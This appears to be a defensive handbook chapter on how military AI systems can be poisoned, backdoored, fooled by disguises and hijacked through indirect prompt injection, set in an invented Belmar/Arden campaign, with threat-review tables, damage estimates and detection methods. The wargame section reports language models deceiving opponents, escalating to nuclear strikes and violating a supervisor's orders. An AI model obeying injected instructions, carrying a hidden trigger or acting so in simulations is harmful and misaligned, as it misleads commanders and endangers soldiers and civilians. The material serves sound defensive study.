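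| Display or network | Alter, delay or block data | A user account, a computer or a network link | Old timestamps, unusual log-ins, or a screen that disagrees with the source | Sound outputs reach officers late, altered or not at all |

### Poisoned training data

Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal poisoning that makes a model worse overall, but poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is much harder to notice. Suppose Arden has poisoned the image model so that it mistakes one type of launcher, under one type of canopy, for a farm trailer. If 3 of the 10,000 images in the coalition's test set show that combination, getting all three wrong lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

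In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. If attacks required this, large language models would be hard to poison, because even a small percentage of their training text is a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

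Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An earlier experiment had poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, which for the same model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

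The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the model behaved normally without the trigger. The fine-tuning result matters more to most headquarters because they are more likely to adapt a model than to build one.

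All of this evidence comes from the laboratory, and it leaves out several things a military attacker would need. The study did not test whether a trigger planted in the original training survives the later training that models get before release. When the team continued training one model on only clean text, a related trigger slowly lost its effect. Producing gibberish is also a simple and conspicuous behaviour, and making a model quietly rank one kind of target lower might take more documents. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents can compromise a language model "of any size", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. The safer conclusion is that a large volume of training data gives little protection by itself. A staff should therefore ask how many outsiders could contribute a few hundred documents.

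The documented poisoning cases outside the laboratory involve civilian systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, so that it would misclassify that type of ransomware.

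Military systems may also have to learn constantly during a campaign. Ben Fawcett, a former Royal Navy officer who works for a company that tests AI robustness, expects that fielded systems may need updates within days (in Wavell Room's *Trust in AI for Operations*). If the Belmar headquarters retrains its image model every week on new drone footage, Arden can influence the training data without access to the coalition's computers, by choosing what to leave in the open.

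### Hidden triggers, suppliers and updates

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, by poisoning data or changing the model directly. The attacker then has to present the trigger once the model is in use. The trigger may be a phrase for a language model, or a pattern or everyday object for an image model. Researchers have poisoned face-recognition models so that sunglasses or earrings cause errors.

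Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a trigger. If it occurs by chance in one image in 100,000, a test on 10,000 images has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, and a single error would look like an ordinary mistake. Searching the software for malicious code may not help either. The hidden behaviour may be spread through the whole model rather than contained in a separate piece of code, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz, which summarises a Military.com article. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is looking for ways to detect such behaviour before deployment.

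Further training doesn't reliably remove a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which triggers survived both fine-tuning by a later user and additional safety training. Souly and colleagues planted their triggers during the original training, and the evidence on whether such triggers survive further training is still inconclusive.

A headquarters that buys its model also depends on everyone who handled it earlier. One company may collect the data, another label it, a third train the model and a fourth build the application around it, and all of them may use free software written by strangers. A supplier can publish a digital fingerprint of each file so the buyer can confirm that nobody changed it in transit. But the fingerprint will still match if somebody tampered with the model before the fingerprint was created. NIST's taxonomy lists designing models that withstand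 this kind of attack as "a critical open problem".

The Pentagon intends to build secure facilities where AI companies can train models directly on classified material such as surveillance reports, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek report that relays MIT Technology Review. An enemy can't edit those reports as easily as a web page, but company staff with security clearance may get limited access, and some of them could then tamper with training. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, also warns in the report that a model might reveal a secret, such as an agent's name, to military users who are not cleared to know it.

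After every update, the staff must check again how an adversary could compromise the system. If the supplier retrained the model between versions 4 and 5, a staff that examined version 4 knows little about version 5. Installing updates quickly is good practice against ordinary hacking, but it leaves less time to examine them.

### Disguises and decoys in front of the sensors

Evasion changes a model's input without changing the model itself. Most early examples were tricks on image classifiers, such as a turtle that a model labelled a rifle, or a few pieces of tape that could make a self-driving car speed through a stop sign.

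Military trials have since produced cruder and more practical versions. Fawcett describes a US Marine Corps exercise with a detector meant to spot people approaching a perimeter. Some troops got past it by dressing as trees, others by hiding under a cardboard box or rolling along the ground. He thinks the detector was almost certainly a basic prototype. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* describes work by the US Army Research Laboratory in which stickers on vehicles stopped AI from recognising them as military targets in urban and forest settings. Both accounts are second-hand and give no success rates, so they show that the weakness exists but not how a current detector would perform.

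Criminals who attack commercial systems also seem to prefer simple methods. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had marked as uncertain, and found 100 designed to deceive it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal disguise. The Belmar staff should likewise expect an adversary to use netting, paint and wooden decoy launchers before calculated disguises.

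Arden would also need to learn which disguises work. In laboratories, attackers who can query a model and see its outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts to fool it. Arden can't query the coalition's detector. It can get the same information by seeing which vehicles the coalition strikes, but this is slow and Arden loses vehicles. It could learn much faster if the detector derives from a commercial model that anyone can obtain, because a disguise that works on one model often works on another.

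People are good at spotting many of these tricks if they see the original image. David Danks, a philosopher who wrote about the problem for IEEE Spectrum, therefore recommends keeping a person in or on the loop wherever possible. But he warns that AI in surveillance systems often sorts far more data than people could look at. Some sensors do the first sorting themselves and may not keep the original image.

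### Documents that carry instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, as text, so a document can contain a sentence that the model treats as an order. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies that sentence. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts it in a web page, email or report that the model will read later, and the user may never see it.

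Suppose the Belmar headquarters uses a language model to summarise notices from the ports. Arden slips in a notice that looks like an ordinary list of berths but contains a hidden instruction to leave out any mention of berth 4. The officer receives a fluent summary that is accurate except that it omits berth 4, which has closed. Vassilev and colleagues list experiments in which injected text made models give false summaries, suppress sources, stop using a particular tool, waste time on pointless tasks or send private data to an outsider. The attacker only needs to be able to put a document where the model will read it.

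False content can mislead a system even if it contains no hidden instructions. Many systems search a library of documents before they answer, and in one experiment a single crafted document in the library changed a model's output in several ways that suited the attacker.

Researchers have successfully used attacks of this kind against well-known commercial products. ExecutiveGov reports one experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a connected Google Drive account, and another in which an injection took over a smart-home system. Neither ExecutiveGov nor NIST's taxonomy gives a success rate for indirect injection, so these cases do not show how often it would succeed against a military system with filters and restricted permissions. The taxonomy says current defences cannot stop every technique, and suggests that designers assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted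 material.

### The network and the screen

Even if the model and its inputs are sound, Arden can still interfere with what reaches the commander. If it blocks the feed from one sector of the front, the launchers there stay on the map at their last detected positions, and the sector looks quiet. The only visible sign may be an old timestamp that nobody checks. Homeland Security Newswire expects adversaries to attack networks, data centres and undersea cables as well as the data itself.

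Some attacks may succeed because officers notice them. Thompson recommends undermining an opponent's trust in its AI, and Fawcett points out that fear of manipulation can lead users to disregard a system that still works correctly. Arden might therefore make an obvious change to one symbol on the map so that the staff finds it and starts to doubt the other symbols.

### What the public record shows about war

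The real-world cases in NIST's taxonomy involve civilian systems: a chatbot, a spam filter, a malware scanner, identity checks and a detector of fraudulent websites. Homeland Security Newswire warns about corrupted military data, but its example is the near-boarding of the Chinese merchant ship, which it does not describe as an attack. None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a fielded military AI system, planting a trigger in it or injecting instructions into it.

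A lack of public reports is weak evidence that attacks on military AI are rare. A successful attacker has good reason to keep quiet, and an armed force that discovers an attack will probably classify it. Other forces may never discover that they were attacked. Research has also concentrated on what military AI can do when it works. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, finds that little attention has gone to how disrupting such systems could threaten stability between states. For planning purposes, the frequency of these attacks in war is unknown.

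### What a campaign-level system adds

A campaign headquarters draws on many more data sources than a single weapon does. If each of the 179 sources in US Central Command's version of Maven had an independent one-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of carrying corrupted data in a given month, the chance that at least one did would be about 16 percent. According to Homeland Security Newswire, more data makes a decision-support system more useful but also more exposed.

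More sources can also help the defence, because a false radar return may conflict with a photograph. This works only if the sources are independent. If a commercial satellite company supplies both the coalition's images and the base map, one corrupted delivery can make both show the same false information.

Allied networks make it harder to judge whether reports are independent. Ukraine's Delta platform combines drone, satellite, sensor and human reports in one picture and follows NATO standards, which make it easier for allies to connect their systems. In the Belmar campaign, a false sighting might enter through a border police station with poor security, pass through two allied headquarters and reach the coalition's staff as two separate reports. The staff may have no right to inspect either ally's software, or even to know which model produced each report.

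An adversary could try to influence commercial language models by publishing text online, because their makers train them partly on public text. The Pentagon offers such models to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists which found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, had tried to get AI models to repeat Russian disinformation. Later research by the Atlantic Council found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. Because this is a real campaign, it is better evidence of an adversary's intentions than a laboratory study, but its effect on the models is less clear. The chatbots may have cited the sites because they found them in live web searches or because the sites were in their training data, and only the second would affect a military version without web access.

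When AI agents pass work to one another, an attacker can influence agents they cannot contact directly. Suppose one agent at the Belmar headquarters reads incoming reports, a second uses its summaries to plan supply movements, and a third books the trains. Sixty outside organisations can send reports to the first agent, and nobody outside the headquarters can contact the third. But an instruction hidden in a report can pass into the summary, then into the plan, and reach the booking agent as a routine request from a trusted agent. All sixty organisations, and anyone who has broken into their email, can therefore influence the train bookings. Researchers have also demonstrated injected text that makes a model forward it to others, like a computer worm. Vassilev and colleagues describe security research on agents as still in its early stages, so a staff that connects several agents has little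 tested experience to rely on.

### A threat review the staff can fill in

The review below has one row for each component. Engineers can usually say what a component does and who has a password for it. Intelligence officers know what Arden can do, and the officers who use the tool know which checks people actually carry out. The first two rows contain invented details for the Belmar campaign, and the rest are blank for a staff to complete.

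| Component | Who can reach it | Effect if corrupted | Existing check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model that labels launchers | The developer's staff, the labelling contractor, anyone who can issue an update, and Arden through what it shows the drones between weekly retrainings | Chosen launchers pass as farm vehicles, and milk tankers move up the target list | The developer tests each update on 2,000 stored images | High: the developer chose the images, and a hidden trigger would probably not be among them |
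| Language model that summarises port and rail reports | Two port companies, the railway, three allied staffs, and anyone who has broken into their email | A summary leaves out a closed berth, or the planning agent receives a false instruction | An officer compares one summary in 20 with the original report | High: most reports go unchecked, and hidden text may not be visible in the original |
| Training data from outside suppliers | | | | |
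| Drone and satellite feeds | | | | |
| Agents that draft or send orders | | | | |
| Network and commander's display | | | | |

The column for existing checks should describe what happens on a busy day, even if the manual requires something different. To rate the remaining risk, the staff can ask whether the check would catch a competent attacker before the harm was done. In the second row, an officer has a 5 percent chance of opening any particular report. If Arden sends one bad report a day for ten days, the officer has about a 40 percent chance of opening at least one, and would still have to notice something wrong in it.

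The staff should look separately at any name that appears more than once in the second column. If the labelling contractor also maintains the base map, officers who use the map to check a label are relying on the same company twice. The staff should repeat the review whenever a supplier issues an update, an ally connects a new system or the command gives an agent more authority. If the booking agent gains permission to send trains without an officer's approval, the threat in the second row becomes more serious even though the language model hasn't changed.

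## Estimating what a compromised system does to a campaign

A completed threat review lists the places where Arden could interfere with the coalition's AI. To decide which of them deserve money and officers' time, the staff also has to estimate how much damage each compromise would do to the campaign.

There is no confirmed public case of an enemy corrupting a fielded military AI system, so any estimate of the damage from a compromise is an inference from simulations, invented examples, and accidents that involved no tampering. Even the effects of uncompromised systems are hard to establish. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting, but that does not show that the AI caused the rise.

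### Corrupting the system, or only its reputation

Arden could try to make the headquarters trust a corrupted system or abandon a sound one. Both outcomes are among Thompson's four combinations of trust and soundness, and Thompson treats both as military deception. US doctrine already distinguishes deception that makes an opponent confident of something false from deception that leaves the opponent unsure what to believe.

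In the Belmar campaign, false confidence would help Arden most in week five, when the coalition's brigades reach the bridge. The image model has worked well for a month. One morning it starts labelling Arden's launchers as farm trailers and a column of coalition engineers as an Arden unit. Officers approve a strike on the engineers and several more on milk tankers. The map also shows Arden's vehicles gathering in the west, so the commander sends the reserve battalion 60 kilometres that way, where it finds no enemy forces.

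The supply software then reroutes convoys by itself. The staff had allowed this only on roads outside the range of Arden's rockets, but the software measures that range from the launchers shown on the map. Because the launchers are missing from the map, the software treats the coast road as out of range and sends forty trucks within reach of the rockets. The staff followed its rule, but the rule gave no protection because it relied on the corrupted data.

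Thompson advises a deceiver to time the failure to coincide with an attack, so that the opponent must handle both at once. Arden, for example, would attack the bridge while the reserve battalion was 60 kilometres away. Thompson also sees two risks for the deceiver. The opponent may find and repair the fault, and would then have a sound system that the deceiver has encouraged everyone to trust. A misdirected strike may also kill civilians and create a demand for retaliation that neither side wanted.

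Arden may be able to make the coalition abandon a sound system without having access to it. In Thompson's example, a satellite photographs a decoy aircraft on a runway. The deceiver hides the decoy and then publicises the real aircraft's presence in another country, so that the AI seems to have made a mistake. After several such episodes, the opponent may start an investigation, delay using the system or give its work back to people.

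The Belmar headquarters would lose time. With software assembling the evidence, 20 reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each target can handle 480 a day. Without it, each target takes an hour and they can handle 160. After three days, 960 targets that they would have reviewed with the software are still waiting. Launcher crews that move every 15 minutes are safe from any strike that needs this review. The commander might then borrow officers from the supply staff, which would also slow the convoys.

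Doubt is hard to sustain, because officers see a sound system give good results every day. Thompson compares the problem with the Normandy landings in 1944, when the Allies needed German commanders to keep expecting the main landing at Pas de Calais until enough troops were ashore. Arden might need only three days of doubt in week five. Thompson did not test either kind of deception, so it is unclear how easily a real staff would fall for either.

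The two aims also reinforce each other. Once the coalition finds that its image model is corrupt, its officers may also stop trusting the supply software, even if that software works properly and only needs correct launcher positions.

### Scharre's account of operational risk

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) sets law and ethics aside and compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that need a person's approval for each target. His central idea for thinking about the size of such failures is damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system works, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long correction takes.

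He illustrates this with weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator already has in mind. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself on its first target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could search just as widely and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. If all three used the same targeting software and it began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM would probably do the least damage and the drone the most.

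Identical weapons are likely to share a software flaw, so Scharre says commanders should add up the damage that every copy in use could do. Thousands of people, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 support part of Scharre's argument. Two of the system's 11 engagements in the invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft. People were in control and failed to prevent either accident, but they could halt the system afterwards. Scharre thinks a version that nobody could halt might have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

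Applying this to a decision-support system goes beyond what Scharre argues. In his account, a person who approves each strike keeps one failure from leading straight to the next. He assumes, in a footnote, that this person has enough information to make a real decision. If the Belmar officers see only what the corrupted software shows them, that assumption fails, and strikes continue until somebody discovers the problem another way, much as they would with an autonomous weapon.

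### Putting numbers on the damage

Scharre gives no formula, but his reasoning suggests multiplying the number of strikes per hour by the share that the compromise misdirects and by the hours until somebody discovers it. In a hypothetical case where a headquarters makes 30 strikes an hour, the compromise misdirects 4 percent of them, and discovery takes 5 hours, the result is 30 × 0.04 × 5 = 6 wrongful strikes, on top of the mistakes the software would make anyway. If three headquarters use the same model at the same pace, the total is 18.

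Six is an average. If the errors fell at random, the number at one headquarters would usually be between 2 and 11. But Arden may be able to choose where the errors fall, and six strikes on empty fields would do much less harm than one on the engineers. The formula also leaves out the misplaced battalion and the trucks on the coast road. Because the staff does not know which of its 150 strikes were wrong, it has to recheck them all. At 20 minutes per strike, that takes 50 hours of officers' time.

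Discovery time is the hardest of these figures to estimate. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took eight minutes to find that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another had stuck open. They were working in the plant's own control room, and no enemy was hiding anything from them. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the strike on the Minab school that the United States was responsible.

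Discovering that one strike was wrong also doesn't show that the model is corrupt. The Belmar staff may treat the strike on the first milk tanker as an ordinary error. If the same software assesses strike results, it may even record the tanker as a destroyed launcher, and the 5 hours could become days.

Three headquarters that share a model also have three chances to notice a fault in it. Suppose each takes 5 hours on average to discover the fault, is equally likely to discover it at any moment, and works independently of the others. The first discovery then comes after 1 hour and 40 minutes on average. If that headquarters warns the others immediately and all three stop, the expected total falls from 18 wrongful strikes to 6. A fast warning system can therefore cancel out the extra damage from sharing the model, as long as the headquarters do not all check the same false data.

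### Why the harm spreads

A corrupted model repeats its error wherever the same canopy appears, day and night, whereas an officer who misreads the canopy in a photograph does so on one shift, and a colleague may read the next photograph correctly. Even rare errors add up over a campaign. Scharre points out that a seemingly safe weapon, with a one in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces in each encounter, could hit them hundreds of times in a campaign with millions of encounters.

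Shared models create common-mode failure, in which several units fail at once because they depend on the same faulty component. Scharre uses the term a little more broadly, for a single event that disables systems that seemed independent. At Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, for example, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

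The three headquarters face a similar choice. If each model has a 10 percent chance of compromise during the campaign, sharing one model creates a 10 percent chance that all three headquarters fail together. With separate models and independent risks, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 27 percent, but the chance that all three fail drops to 0.1 percent. The expected number of wrongful strikes is 1.8 either way, but separate models make it very likely that at least one headquarters still has a working system. This advantage disappears if all three developers trained their models on the same corrupted images.

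False information also becomes the starting point for later decisions. In the Belmar example, the launchers vanish from the map at 06:00. The supply software reroutes the convoys at 07:00, and at 09:00 the commander moves an air defence battery away from the coast road because the threat there seems to have gone. The staff then schedules no drone flights over the area for the next day, since nothing there appears to need watching. If engineers switch off the image model at 11:00, they prevent further mislabelling, but the convoy routes, the battery's position and the drone schedule are still based on the false map.

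Allies can extend the damage beyond the coalition's control. Belmar's army receives the target list and fires its rockets at a milk tanker that it believes is a launcher. It then reports a destroyed launcher to the coalition, which appears to confirm that the target was real. When the coalition discovers the fault, it can stop its own strikes at once, but Belmar's army may keep firing until the warning reaches its batteries.

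### Escalation between states

The most serious damage would be a wider war. Zachary Davis, in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, notes that actions at the operational level can spill over to the strategic level, which he associates mainly with major conflict between great powers. (He is a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, not the Davis who proposed dividing planning by function.)

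A false warning can lead to a wider war. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet automated system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Scharre writes that having a person in the loop may have prevented a catastrophe, though he accepts that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a different report.

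Nobody had tampered with the Soviet early-warning system. An attacker who wanted to start a war and knew how Petrov reasoned would have shown him hundreds of missiles. Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that AI can contribute to this danger even if it has no control over nuclear weapons, because an attack on the AI that sorts intelligence could distort leaders' view of the situation.

A second danger is that one side misreads the other's intentions. Davis warns that AI may make it possible to find and strike mobile missiles or nuclear weapons. He argues that even the perception of an advantage in striking first can lead to miscalculation. Suppose Corven, an invented ally of Arden, keeps nuclear missiles on trucks near the border. The corrupted image model labels them as Arden's launchers, and coalition drones begin to follow them. Corven takes this as preparation to destroy its nuclear force,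 though the coalition thinks it is continuing its campaign against Arden.

Automated systems could also trigger each other's actions. Scharre and Danks both compare this with stock-market "flash crashes". On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that a program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to it. Some researchers dispute this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The crash may therefore have involved both an unplanned interaction between programs and a deliberate effort to exploit predictable software. An enemy could try to exploit military software in the same way.

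A military version might begin with a single radar. The coalition's software sends two drones to watch every new Arden radar, and Arden's software switches on another radar for every new drone. The coalition sends 2 drones in the first round, 4 in the second and 32 in the fifth. If each round takes three minutes, all five take 15 minutes. If an officer takes 20 minutes to approve each round, they take more than an hour and a half, which leaves time to ask why Arden is switching on so many radars.

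The comparison with markets has limits. Stock exchanges have regulators and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and these tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. War is more dangerous in this respect because, as Scharre says, nobody can call a time-out. But the coalition would run out of drones, and drones take time to fly, whereas trading programs can trade shares almost instantly. The comparison therefore fits air defence, jamming and cyber operations much better than it fits a campaign plan that has to wait for ships and officers.

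### What the wargames tested

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of simulated states in nuclear crises spanning more than 300 turns. According to a summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), all of the models readily crossed nuclear thresholds, deceived their opponents and reasoned about what those opponents were thinking. The simulations were all in English.

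*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 somewhat older models, including Claude 3.5 and o3-mini. The models took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Some of the nuclear strikes violated a supervisor's orders.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) partly repeats a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, a single model plays eight nations for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers run each simulation ten times. The nations choose from a fixed list of actions, and after each day a language model updates the state of the world. Actions score from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the original experiment, every model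 escalated somewhat at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

Ten runs are too few to measure rare behaviour. If a model used nuclear weapons in 5 percent of its runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in ten runs would be only 40 percent. The models also played governments that could act on their own decisions, whereas a campaign headquarters uses them to advise people.

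More importantly, the experiments tested ordinary commercial models, not ones an adversary had corrupted. The nearest evidence comes from 2024, when Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' responses. False reports might therefore change a model's advice considerably, but to measure the effect, researchers would have to give a model false reports and compare the results.

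### When a human in the loop contains the damage

Officials often answer such worries by saying that a person approves every strike. Whether this approval limits the damage depends mostly on what that person can see. Scharre gives an example from the 1999 air war over Kosovo in which human control clearly limited the damage. An air headquarters sent two F-15E crews the coordinates of a Serbian radar. A weapons officer steered the weapon using an infrared picture from its nose, and as it closed in, the outline of a church appeared. Three seconds before impact, the officer turned the weapon into an empty field.

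| Case | What the person could compare with the machine or the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | A live picture of the target | The officer diverted the weapon |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Knowledge of what a real attack would look like | Petrov reported a malfunction |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | A friend-or-foe system that also failed | The operator approved the shot, which killed the crew |
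| Minab school, 2026 | For most reviewers, little beyond the same outdated record | The strike went ahead |

None of these cases involved a known attack on the system, and four cases are too few to show how often people catch errors. But they fit the explanation that people could stop a mistake because they had information that did not come from the faulty source.

According to The Decoder, staff had reviewed the building at Minab several times, but no one had corrected the database, and the imagery was reportedly seven years old. Semafor reports that people would also have looked over the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours, but they had little reason to doubt this one without newer images for comparison.

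Livingstone reports that the Claude model inside Maven ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A false record could therefore affect the legal justification as well as the map and the ranking.

In the damage estimate, the officers approve all 30 strikes an hour but see only the corrupted picture, so they stop none of the six wrongful strikes over 5 hours. If they had independent evidence for every strike and caught 80 percent of the errors, about 1.2 wrongful strikes would go ahead in that time. They would also refuse about one wrongful strike an hour, which would give the staff an early reason to suspect the model. If the staff paused after the first hour, the expected number of wrongful strikes would fall to about 0.24.

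Independent evidence is easier to get for a strike than for a campaign decision. An officer can check a suspected launcher against live video. But the claim that Arden is gathering its forces in the west summarises hundreds of reports, and no single picture can confirm it. Before sending the reserve battalion, the commander could ask a patrol in the west what it sees, or ask an ally whose reports do not pass through the coalition's software. This might take two hours, and if the threat is real, the coalition could lose the bridge because of the delay.

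## Detecting a compromise and commanding without the system

A commander cannot send a patrol to confirm everything the software reports. The staff needs routine checks that take less effort and show when to suspect the system, and a way to keep the campaign going without it. The staff has to do some of this work before the system is first used, because nobody can assemble the records and test cases in the middle of a crisis.

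### Records and tests before use

A provenance record shows where a system's data, models and software came from and who has changed them. Suppose the coalition retrains its image model every week and learns on day 30 that Arden staged some of the scenes coalition drones filmed in week two. If the record shows which footage went into each version, engineers can return to the last version trained before that week and warn two allied headquarters that used the same footage. Without the record, they have to suspect every version. The record would not have revealed the staging, however, because the footage did come from the coalition's own drones and its recorded origin would be correct.

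The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, requires evidence of the components and build history of all software on the department's networks. It also requires software teams to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". Read literally, this wording covers an AI assistant that helped write a program, but not the drone footage used to train a fielded image model. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) also presents these as rules for programming with AI. The instruction's mention of tracing "AI-driven components" suggests a wider aim, but a command that wants a training record for every model it uses should ask for one in the contract.

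The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) comes closer to what the Belmar staff would need. It recommends documenting the origin and reliability of data, and lists poisoned datasets and compromised commercial products among the risks of buying AI. But most of it is advice that each organisation can adapt, and it does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation.

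Testing can reveal faults that don't show up in records. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to keep an independent set of cases that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set should include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs, and grow over time. It needs to stay secret because a developer who knows the cases can tune a model to pass them, and a saboteur in the developer's office can make the model behave well on them. If the Belmar staff holds back 500 images and tests the model on them after every update, a sudden drop in accuracy shows that something has changed. Once the supplier has seen those images, the staff needs new ones.

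The manual also requires testers to attack the system, including with poisoned data and misleading inputs. This catches weaknesses that the testers think to look for. A system with a hidden trigger can still pass both kinds of test. The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the language models that draft courses of action.

It is also unclear how well such tests predict what would happen in a war. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme to build a "red team" that attacks military AI as an enemy would. Researchers have mostly demonstrated these attacks under controlled conditions, and DARPA says the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". In DARPA's launch announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said nobody had a well-developed way to check deployed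 systems for such vulnerabilities.

SABER is due to last 24 months. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, it begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises and tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. The teams then repeat the work with drones and write up what they learned. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that teams will receive different amounts of information about their targets, to show how much an attacker's access matters. They also have to consider several sensors, because the ground vehicle has laser ranging as well as cameras. One contractor, Kitware, is developing attacks that work on physical objects. No results from the exercises appear to be public.

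Bastian told SIGNAL Media that testing has concentrated too much on the model and should also cover the sensors, data links and surroundings. The same applies to a campaign headquarters. But SABER tests vehicles and aircraft, so even if its results are good, the Belmar staff would learn little from them about software that ranks targets or summarises port reports.

### Checks while the system is running

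The most useful check during a campaign is to compare the system's output with something that does not share its data. The Department of Defense's testing manual describes one version, called differential testing, which compares similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Suppose the coalition buys a second image model, trained by another company on other pictures. Both models label the same 1,000 vehicles a day and normally disagree about 30. One morning Arden activates a trigger that makes the first model label five launchers as farm trailers, and the number of disagreements rises to 35.

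Nobody would notice this from the total, which often varies by five from day to day. But an officer who spends two minutes on each disagreement can review all 35 in 70 minutes, and five of them will be pictures of launchers. The method misses anything that fools both models, such as a well-made decoy. It also works less well for courses of action, because two sound planning tools can recommend different plans for good reasons.

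The staff should also watch for drift, a gradual change in a model's inputs or performance. The Department of War's instruction requires commands to set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability and monitor them continuously in operation. Drift monitoring can reveal broad poisoning, but a change of season or a real withdrawal of Arden's launchers can also cause drift, so someone has to find the cause. Monitoring will probably miss a fault confined to a few vehicles. A patient enemy can also poison the model slowly enough to stay below the alert threshold. Suppose Arden's poisoning cuts the number of launchers the model finds by 10 percent a week. If the staff compares each week only with the one before, no single drop looks alarming, but after five weeks the number has fallen by 41 percent. A comparison with a fixed baseline from before the campaign would show the whole drop.

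The staff can also test the software with cases whose answers they already know. They might insert 60 pictures a day that a sound model always labels correctly. If a compromise spoils 5 percent of all labels, there is about a 95 percent chance each day that at least one of the 60 will be mislabeled. If it spoils only one label in 1,000, the chance is about 6 percent. The test therefore catches general corruption quickly but is nearly useless against a compromise that only a narrow set of inputs triggers. The test pictures must look like live ones, or tampered software could treat them differently, and the staff must keep them off the commander's map.

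An enemy can attack the monitoring too. The Department of Defense's guide describes hostile queries and data that make monitoring more expensive. The guide also lets the responsible official waive monitoring with a documented reason, and it leaves AI officials and system owners to set performance thresholds. It requires security reviews at least once a year, which is far too seldom for a forty-day campaign. The Department of War (2025) has since announced a new approach to cybersecurity risk, promising continuous monitoring and active defence.

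### What one alarm means

Each of these checks will sometimes raise an alarm about a sound system. To see how much an alarm should worry a commander, suppose (with invented figures) that a system is compromised on 1 day in 1,000, and that a check raises an alarm on 90 percent of compromised days and 1 percent of sound ones.

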